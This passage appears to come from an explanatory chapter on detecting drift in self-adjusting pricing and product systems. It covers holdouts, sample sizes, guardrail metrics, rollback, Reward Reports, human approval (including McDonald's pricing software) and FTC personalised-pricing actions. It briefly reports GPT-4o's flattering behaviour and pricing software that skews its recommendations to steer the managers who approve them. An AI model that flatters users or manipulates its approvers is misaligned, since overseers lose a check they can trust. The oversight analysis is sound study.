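The objection to a fixed reference is that it keeps raising alarms when nothing is wrong. Lemonade sells better in July than in March, so if the reference is a March launch, every summer will look like a fault. And if the system has found a better recipe, a weekly alarm that the recipe has changed is a nuisance.

Seasonal changes are easier to handle when testing the system's own choices, such as prices. The written price limits apply all year, so a price above them should trigger an alarm even during a heatwave. For sales and ratings, the owner can keep a fixed reference for each month and compare each July with the July of the launch year. Comparing with the previous July would make the reference move again, though more slowly. A price that rises 5% a year would pass that test with a 5% limit and be 63% higher after ten years.

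A chain in its first year has no sales from a previous July to compare with this July's. It can estimate how much sales should rise with temperature and monitor the difference between actual and expected sales, but a wrong estimate will cause false alarms or hide real changes. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, lists telling genuine shifts from seasonal ones as an open problem.

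Legitimate adaptation requires a tolerance, so that small changes don't raise an alarm, and a decision by the owner about larger ones. The tolerance can also be built into the test. According to SigmaXL, some statisticians recommend raising *k* from 0.5 to about 0.9 standard deviations, so that a cumulative sum responds mainly to shifts large enough to matter in practice. A change beyond the tolerance should raise an alarm even when the new recipe is better, because the owner has not yet agreed to it. The alarm stops once the owner approves the recipe.

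If new versions were routinely approved as the reference, the reference would change along with the product, so it is sensible to keep the launch version on file and compare the current product with it at least once a year. Comparing the product with last week's version still helps catch sudden faults, such as a price of $50 caused by a missing decimal point.

### Outcomes that arrive late

Some outcomes take too long to be useful as an alarm. The chain can't know until next summer whether this summer's customers will come back. A bank that predicts whether borrowers will default within a year has to wait a year to check its predictions, and by then it has made many new loans.

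*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that engineers usually watch the inputs in the meantime, even though changes in the inputs correlate only weakly with losses in performance. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) explains that tests on single inputs don't measure the model's performance, so they can raise an alarm when performance hasn't dropped. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) points out that many shifts in the data do no significant harm. The festival crowd at the lemonade kiosks was one such shift.

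Another substitute is the model's own confidence. If a model gives each of 100 customers an 80% chance of returning, about 80 should return, so the operator can estimate its accuracy before any of them do. *FMMO* (2026) calls the estimate's reliance on the model's scores, rather than on actual outcomes, a key limitation. If a rival opens and only 60 customers return, the model may still give each one an 80% chance, and the estimated accuracy would stay at 80% when the true figure is 60%.

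Late outcomes interfere less with detecting drift than with detecting bad predictions, because the system's choices and the results of some direct checks are known at once. The owner can see immediately that a recipe with 73 g of sugar is over a limit of 70 g, and has to wait only to learn whether a change within the limits is driving people away.

A missing outcome also affects what to do after an alarm. The usual response is to retrain the model on recent data, but *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) warns that apparent drift is sometimes corrupted data. If the kiosks' tills start recording every sale of two bottles as one, demand will seem to have fallen, and retraining will make the system order too little. The paper proposes alerting a person when there are signs of drift but the conditions for safe retraining aren't met, and going back to the previous version if the retrained one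 does worse. A self-adjusting product needs this rule more than most software because it will retrain on the bad data unless somebody stops it.

### Many tests and repeated looks

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate will raise false alarms often if an owner runs it every day on many measurements. With 14 independent measurements, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 51% a day. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the accepted risk by the number of tests, so each of the 14 would use a threshold of 0.36%. This brings the chance of any false alarm back to about 5% a day, but each test needs stronger evidence and will miss more real changes.

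Testing data repeatedly as it accumulates causes a similar problem. If the chain compares two equally good recipes once, at the end of an A/B test, it has a 5% chance of finding a false difference. If it checks ten times at evenly spaced points and stops at the first apparent difference, the chance is about 19%.

The waiting times for control charts and cumulative sums allow for daily looks, because they are measured in days until the first false alarm. They don't allow for running many charts at once. If each of twenty kiosks has five pairs of cumulative sums with *h* = 5, the chain's 100 pairs will together produce a false alarm about every five days. Raising *h* to about 9.4 would reduce that to one a year. A shift of one standard deviation would then take about 19 days to detect instead of 10, which most owners would probably accept.

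Few researchers have systematically studied how often detectors raise false alarms in practice, according to *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026). Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring with a public dataset that has 14 inputs. Each day's records were a random sample from the same data as the reference, so every alarm was false.

| Records per day | Days with a false PSI alarm, out of 30 |
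|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 29 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 300 | 0 |

The alarm threshold was 0.2. An owner who got an alarm every day would soon ignore them, including the first real one. The results are credible because small samples also made the index far too high in an earlier simulation by Potgieter and colleagues. With 40 ratings per batch, the lemonade chain would be in the worst part of this table.

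Singh's results for other tests are harder to trust. He recommends the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test*, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It raised a false alarm on fewer than one day in 30 at every sample size and detected up to 90% of the days with a real shift. But at a threshold of 5%, even a single test a day should raise about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, and Singh doesn't explain why he found so few. He also reports that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, although his detailed results are identical with and without it. Another test, maximum mean discrepancy, also raised few false alarms but missed almost every real shift.

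This was also a simulation with invented shifts, so it doesn't show how often detectors fail in a working business. The evidence from deployed systems is mostly engineers' complaints. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* counts 15 sources that report trouble with alert quality and threshold setting, and 19 that try to address it. The problems it still lists as unsolved are repeated alarms, false alarms, several alarms for one failure, excessive sensitivity in very large systems, and the difficulty of connecting a detected shift to any effect on the business.

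## Holdouts, limits and outside checks

Even a correct alarm doesn't show what caused the change. Suppose 40% of the lemonade chain's customers used to buy again within a month, and an alarm sounds when the figure falls to 36%. The system has made the recipe sweeter, but a rival has also opened and the summer has been cool. Comparing this summer's customers with last summer's can't separate the effects of these changes, because all three happened at the same time.

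A *holdout* is a group of customers whom the owner keeps on an unchanged version of the product. If repeat purchase in the holdout has fallen from 40% to 37% over the same months, about three of the four lost points come from things that affected everybody, such as the rival and the weather, and the system caused the remaining point. If the holdout had stayed at 40%, the system would be responsible for the whole drop.

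The holdout shows the combined effect of everything the system has changed since the holdout began. If the recipe and the price have both changed, the owner still has to test them separately to find out which change is driving people away.

### How many customers it takes

A common rule gives the number of customers needed in each of two equal groups:

16*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the usual rate, *d* is the smallest difference the owner wants to detect, and *p*(1 − *p*) is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² = 15.7, rounded up. A 5% risk of a false alarm corresponds to 1.96 standard errors, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference corresponds to 0.84. The factor of 2 accounts for chance error in both groups.

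To detect a fall in the repeat purchase rate from 40% to 39%, the chain needs 16 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.01² = 38,400 customers per group. The last column below assumes the chain sells 100 bottles a day, each to a different person.

| Drop from 40% | Customers per group | Days to serve both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 38,400 | 768 |
| 2 points | 9,600 | 192 |
| 5 points | 1,536 | 31 |
| 10 points | 384 | 8 |

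A small chain therefore can't detect a one-point loss soon enough for the result to be useful, and should rely more on written limits and direct checks. A large platform can detect such a loss in time. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that companies such as Facebook run thousands of A/B tests a day and keep a holdout group that gets none of the changes, to measure their cumulative effect over a longer period. He and his co-authors used Facebook's holdout to study the effects of advertising over nine years, longer than any ordinary test would have run.

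The groups don't have to be the same size. With only 5% of customers in the holdout, the chain would need about 20,200 people in it instead of 38,400, because the much larger group on the current version has almost no chance error. But the chain would need about 404,000 customers in total, up from 76,800. A small holdout suits a business with plenty of customers and a strong reason not to keep many of them on an old version.

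The main drawback of a holdout is that some customers miss any improvements. If the chain keeps a tenth of its sales at the launch price of $4 after the system has found that $5 earns more, that tenth brings in $48 a day instead of $50, which is a small loss. Keeping an old recipe may cost more, since the chain has to buy its ingredients, train staff to make it and maintain the old software. A chain that has found a safety fault in the launch recipe shouldn't keep selling it for the sake of a comparison.

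The owner also promises in the written reference that everybody at the same kiosk on the same day will get the same price, so a price holdout has to consist of whole kiosks. This makes the comparison much less precise. Suppose repeat purchase varies between kiosks with a standard deviation of 3 points, because some are beside schools and others beside stations. With ten kiosks in each group, the standard error of the difference is at least 3 × √(2/10) = 1.3 points, however many customers each kiosk serves. Comparing changes since launch instead of current levels removes the differences between kiosks that stay constant.

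### How a holdout gets contaminated

A holdout is useful only if the system's changes don't affect it. But customers can walk from one kiosk to another, which can make a bad change look good.

Suppose the chain has pairs of neighbouring kiosks, and each kiosk sells 200 − 40*p* + 20*r* bottles a day, where *p* is its own price and *r* is its neighbour's. Both start at $5, sell 100 bottles and take $500. The system cuts the price to $4 at one kiosk and leaves the other as a holdout. The cheaper kiosk now sells 140 bottles and takes $560, while the holdout sells 80 and takes $400. Compared with the holdout, the cut appears to raise revenue by 40%. But many of the extra customers came from the holdout. If both kiosks charged $4, each would sell 120 bottles and take $480, so cutting the price at both would lower revenue by 4%.

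Shared reviews tend to have the opposite effect. If people check the chain's rating online before they buy, and a worse recipe drags that rating down, sales will fall at every kiosk, including the ones still selling the old recipe. The measured difference between the groups will be too small, and could be zero. Shared stock can distort the result in either direction. If the new recipe uses up the lemons and the holdout kiosks run out, the new recipe looks better than it is. If one depot supplies both groups and gives the holdout's deliveries priority, the new recipe looks worse than it is.

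The usual answer is to keep the groups further apart, for example by putting whole towns in the holdout and giving them their own stock and ratings page. That leaves fewer independent units to compare. A chain in six towns could compare three towns with the other three, but would learn very little unless the effect was large.

### Google's test of what users learn

Some effects appear only after customers have had time to change their behaviour. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Focusing on the Long-term*, studied one of these on Google's search pages. People learn to ignore ads after seeing many poor ones (*ads blindness*) and pay more attention to ads after seeing good ones (which Google calls *ads sightedness*).

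An invented example shows why a short test misses this. Suppose a page shows two ads and users click each one 6% of the time, which gives 12 clicks per 100 pages. With four ads, the extra ones are less relevant and the average rate falls to 4%, but that still gives 16 clicks. After some months of poorer ads, users look at them less, so the rate falls to 2.8%, or about 11 clicks. A two-week test would show a 33% gain in clicks, while the lasting effect is a 7% loss.

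Running the test for longer is not quite enough, because the difference between the groups then combines the immediate effect of seeing more ads with whatever users have learned. Hohnhold and colleagues separated the two by showing two groups different ads for a long period, then showing both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often people clicked had to come from their earlier experience. But this method gives a result only at the end, and users begin to unlearn the habit as soon as the ads become the same.

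Another version of the design tracks the learning day by day. Google shows the extra ads to one group every day, and to a second group whose members are newly drawn each day, so few of them have had much exposure before. Both groups see the same kind of page each day, so the gap between their click rates measures what the first group has learned so far. Google recognised users by *cookies*, small files stored in a browser. Anyone who deleted the cookie or switched devices could end up in a different group, so the method probably underestimates the learning.

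The study found that the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked drove both blindness and sightedness. The team used this finding to build a model that predicts long-term effects from measurements in a short test. Google then gave ad quality more weight in the auction that decides which ads appear, and cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by 50%.

*Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post by an admirer of the paper, summarizes the result as Google making more money in the long run by advertising less. Hohnhold and colleagues claim more cautiously that attention to user satisfaction can be neutral or even positive for a business in the long term. They worked at Google and used data that outsiders can't check, but the company halved a source of immediate revenue because of the result, which suggests that it took the finding seriously.

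A system retrained every night on ad revenue would have moved in the other direction, since each extra ad did bring in more money that day. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold et al., 2015), which summarizes the work, suggests using the same method for other slow changes, such as how often people visit a website. The lemonade chain could use it to study taste. Half its kiosks would sell a 68 g recipe for a season and the other half a 60 g recipe, and then all of them would sell a 64 g recipe for two weeks. If customers at the 68 g kiosks then wanted more sugar than the others, the recipe would have changed their taste.

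### Staged release and guardrail metrics

A holdout measures damage that some customers have already suffered. To limit that damage, the owner can use a *staged release*, giving a new version to a few customers first and extending it to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. A misplaced decimal point that turns $5.00 into $50.00 would then affect customers at only one kiosk for a morning.

Rare and slow faults can pass through every stage. If a new recipe makes one customer in 1,000 ill, a first stage of 500 customers has a 61% chance of including no cases. A 95% chance of at least one case would take about 3,000 customers, and somebody would still have to connect the illness with the lemonade. Slow faults take time to appear, however many customers are in the test. Cursor can replace its coding model every five hours, which is too short a trial to show whether users come back next month.

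A *guardrail metric* is a quantity that the system doesn't optimise but that must not get worse. The lemonade chain could let the system raise revenue as long as repeat purchases don't fall. Cursor's record of how often Composer edited code worked similarly, because it was separate from the reward and showed the team that something was wrong.

Companies often block a version only if the guardrail worsens by a statistically significant amount, so a slow decline can go unnoticed. Suppose each new version of the lemonade lowers repeat purchase by half a point, and the chain compares it with the previous version using 1,536 customers in each group. That loss is far smaller than the chance error, so the test will detect it only about one time in twenty. Ten such versions would lower repeat purchase from 40% to 35%, and there is roughly a 60% chance that all ten would pass. A holdout of the same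 size, still on the launch version, would have an 80% chance of revealing the full five-point drop.

The owner could instead release a version only if the data rule out a loss of more than, say, one point. This rule is better, but it needs tens of thousands of customers per release, and most self-adjusting products release new versions too often to reach that number. A guardrail also protects only what somebody thought to measure. For example, OpenAI had many release tests for GPT-4o but none for sycophancy.

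### Rollback and hard limits

*Rollback* means going back to an earlier version. It works only if the owner has kept that version in working order, as OpenAI had when it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o. For an automatic system, the owner needs to have kept the old settings and training data as well as the old recipe.

Going back to an old version doesn't fix the cause of the problem. If the chain restores its stock to 100 bottles a day but still treats sales as demand, the next update will cut it to 88 again. Customers may also have changed. Those who have got used to a sweeter recipe will push the system back towards it, and those who stopped coming won't know that the old recipe has returned.

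A *hard limit* is one that the system can't cross, whatever it learns. The chain can turn its written ranges for price and sugar into hard limits. These are easy to add because they don't require testing on customers, statistical analysis or waiting for results.

But a limit applies only to the quantity it names. If the price may not rise above $5.50, a system that also controls the bottle size could sell 400 ml for $5 instead of 500 ml, which is equivalent to charging $6.25 for the full bottle. Limiting the price per litre would close this gap, but the system might then switch to cheaper lemons.

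Limits also don't prevent drift inside the range, such as a move to the self-confirming price of $3. The owner can learn from a system repeatedly reaching a limit, but only if someone records it. The log should therefore contain both the price the system would have chosen and the price it charged. If a kiosk charges its maximum of $5.50 every day for a month, the charged prices alone don't show whether the system would have chosen $5.55 or $9 without the limit.

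### A running record of the objective

To use any of these checks well, the owner needs to know what the system was trying to do at the time. Companies often publish a description of a machine-learning model when they release it, but that description goes out of date if the model keeps learning, and even sooner if staff adjust the objective. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) proposed the *Reward Report*, a document that is updated for as long as the system runs. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) develops the format. Each report records what the designers want the system to optimise and why, which people it affects, how it learns from feedback, how the designers evaluate it, and what has changed since the last edition.

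For the lemonade chain, the list of changes might look like this.

| Date | Change | Who decided | What might go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 May | System starts, with average rating as its objective | Owner | People who dislike sweet drinks stop rating |
| 20 June | Only ratings with a bottle-cap code count | Owner | The chain hears less from people who didn't buy |
| 14 July | Recipe passes 66 g | System | Fewer of May's customers return |
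| 2 August | Sugar limit rises to 75 g | Owner | The limit follows the recipe |

Without the third column, an owner in September would have to rely on memory to tell whether 73 g of sugar was deliberate. In the fourth column, the owner makes a prediction that a later reader can check. The July increase is harder to interpret because the ratings rule of 20 June changed which people the system learns from.

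An owner who doesn't notice the recipe changing won't record it in a Reward Report, and one who is proud of the system may list few things that could go wrong. Both works argue for these reports on the ground that feedback makes such systems unpredictable. That is reasonable, but evidence from companies that had kept the reports for years would be more persuasive.

### When a person has to approve

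A simpler check may be to have a person approve or reject the system's recommendations. IntelligentX's brewer did this and rejected many recipes, but he had advantages that other reviewers may lack. His job was to make good beer, he could taste the result, and he received a recipe only about once a month.

*Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, by Daniel Garcia, Juha Tolvanen and Alexander Wagner, studies hotels where software recommends room prices and a manager sets them. Changing a price takes effort, so managers often leave the old one in place. In the economists' model, the software biases its recommendations to allow for this, and managers end up charging less than ideal prices.

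For example, suppose a kiosk manager charges $5 and ignores any recommendation less than 30 cents away. The software calculates that $5.20 would be best, but the manager would ignore that, so it recommends $5.30 and the manager agrees. The manager has approved a price that neither would have chosen alone. The study shows that the need for approval changes what the system recommends. It doesn't show that removing the manager would be better for an owner with other aims, because it measures success by the hotel's profit.

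A person's approval is also a weaker check if refusing has bad consequences for them. A September 2026 Reuters report, *At McDonald's, AI Decides Price Of Your Big Mac, Discounted Coffee*, describes software that analyses millions of transactions a day and produces an "optimal price" for each item at each of nearly 14,000 US restaurants. The software considers how much local customers seem willing to pay. Most McDonald's restaurants belong to franchisees, who run them under licence and receive its price recommendations at least three times a year.

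On paper, a person approves every price at McDonald's. The company told Reuters that the software is "a tool, not a mandate", and that costs and markets differ even between restaurants a few miles apart. It says that under the franchising standards that took effect in January 2026, franchisees continue to set their own prices with help from outside pricing advisers, and that the company assesses the outcomes.

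Five current or former owners described pressure to follow the software's advice, including phone calls when they didn't. One former franchisee said she had felt free to ignore it. Documents that Reuters reviewed show that McDonald's keeps detailed records of when franchisees depart from the advice and requires them to engage "constructively" with the approved tools. Its chief executive told investors that "pricing non-compliance" sometimes comes up in business reviews, and the company can decide whether a franchisee may renew or open another restaurant. McDonald's called the reporting speculative and uninformed. The documents and the chief executive's remark are stronger evidence than the personal accounts, which come from a handful of people, some in dispute with the company.

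The two sides also want different things. McDonald's earns most of its money from a percentage of its franchisees' revenue, regardless of their profit. Suppose the lemonade chain charged a franchisee 10% of revenue and each bottle cost $1.25 to make. At $5 the chain would get $50 a day and the franchisee $325. At $5.50 the chain would get $49.50 and the franchisee $333. A system set to maximize the chain's income would recommend $5, and the franchisee would earn $8 a day less by accepting. Reuters reports a similar tension, as the software has lately recommended more cautious prices while franchisees face higher wages and rents. This is not drift if head office chose the objective, and former employees of the firm that runs the software said McDonald's regularly supplied rules and targets.

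The best-known price linked to the tool is about $18 for a Big Mac meal at a Connecticut motorway stop. The franchisee there claims in a lawsuit that the software suggested the price in 2023. Reuters could not establish this, and McDonald's disputes it along with the rest of the suit. According to one of the franchisee's court filings, the price caused a national outcry but no loss of sales. If that is right, the restaurant's sales would not have led a system that learned from them to lower the price.

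The tool's effect on overall trade is also unclear. Placer.ai, a data firm, estimates that visits to US McDonald's restaurants were lower than a year earlier in every complete month since March. Without a comparable set of restaurants that kept their old prices, nobody can tell whether the software reduced visits or prevented a larger fall. The franchisees who ignore the software aren't a fair comparison, because they may differ in other ways.

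### What outsiders can see

Customers are unlikely to notice any of this, because each sees only one price. In December 2025 Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, and Groundwork Collaborative, an economic policy group, published the test that exposed Instacart's price experiments. They had nearly 400 people shop for the same basket of groceries at the same time, and the prices of some products differed by as much as 23%.

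Because everybody in the test looked at the same item in the same shop at the same moment, supply, demand and local costs can't explain the different prices, so something in the platform must have assigned them. The test couldn't show by itself how the platform chose who paid more. Instacart said it chose at random. Outsiders could check this by comparing the prices with shoppers' incomes, addresses or buying habits, which should be unrelated to price if the assignment was random.

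Consumer Reports estimated that such differences could cost a family more than $1,200 a year. A family would lose that much only if it kept getting the higher prices. If each new test assigned prices at random, the family would sometimes get the lower ones. Instacart has ended the experiments, but it told Consumer Reports that retailers and food brands could still test promotions and discounts on the platform.

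Consumer Reports ran a similar test on Uber and Lyft in 2026. It compared quotes for 30 routes and found a median gap of 42.4% between the lowest and highest groups of prices, according to the newspaper report *FTC probes data-driven pricing*. This is weaker evidence than the grocery test because people checked within minutes of one another, not at the same moment, and ride prices can change in that time. Both companies say they don't use personal data to set base fares but acknowledge using it for discounts.

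Each of these tests compares different people at a single point in time. To detect drift, outsiders would have to repeat the test and keep the results, much as Anheuser-Busch kept frozen beer. A food inspector who bought a bottle of lemonade every month and measured the sugar would notice a dispenser that was adding too much, even if the chain's own log still recorded 60 g.

### The Federal Trade Commission

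Regulators can demand records that no shopper could collect. The *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing*, issued by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on 19 August 2026, sets out how the agency intends to treat prices based on an individual's personal data. Congress has not given the FTC power to ban such prices outright, but the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. It considers a personalised price likely to be unfair or deceptive if customers reasonably expect everyone to pay the same and the seller doesn't tell them otherwise.

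Under the proposal, the seller should disclose clearly that the price is personalised, on what basis and using which types of data. Calling a price "specially selected" would probably not be enough. The FTC gives examples of prices that would raise concerns without adequate disclosure. In one, a grocer charges more for milk because its data show several children in the home. In another, a retailer's website charges more once the shopper is in its car park, which resembles a case that California prosecutors brought against Target in 2022. The Los Angeles Times reports that the prosecutors alleged Target's app raised prices when customers entered a shop. Target denied personalising prices but agreed to pay $5 million and accepted a ban on using location technology to raise them.

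The statement would not bind the FTC or anyone else, and the agency would still have to prove in each case that a company had broken an existing law. The FTC also concedes that nobody knows how widespread the practice is. The public comment period closed on 25 September with more than 3,700 responses, according to National Law Review's *FTC to Launch New Study on Personalized Pricing*.

On 28 October the FTC ordered Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart to explain how they set prices. National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* reports that most of the questions go back to January 2023, and that some also cover how firms set gig workers' pay. The companies have 45 days from receiving the orders to answer. Delta, JetBlue, Instacart and Target have publicly denied using personal information to set individual prices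 or to raise them. Legal 500's *FTC's Section 6(b) Orders On Personalized Pricing And Pay* (2026) points out that the orders begin a study and do not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

Both actions concern personalised pricing and disclosure, not drift itself. If the lemonade system raised its price by 1% a week for everybody, the proposal would not require the chain to disclose anything, because customers at the same kiosk would still pay the same price. A test that assigned prices at random, as Instacart said its own did, also seems to fall outside a policy about personal data. A company could also fully disclose its personalised prices while its system moved them to levels nobody had chosen. The October orders may still uncover such cases, since they cover the companies' inputs, pricing tools, A/B tests and internal messages. Most answers are due in mid-December 2026.
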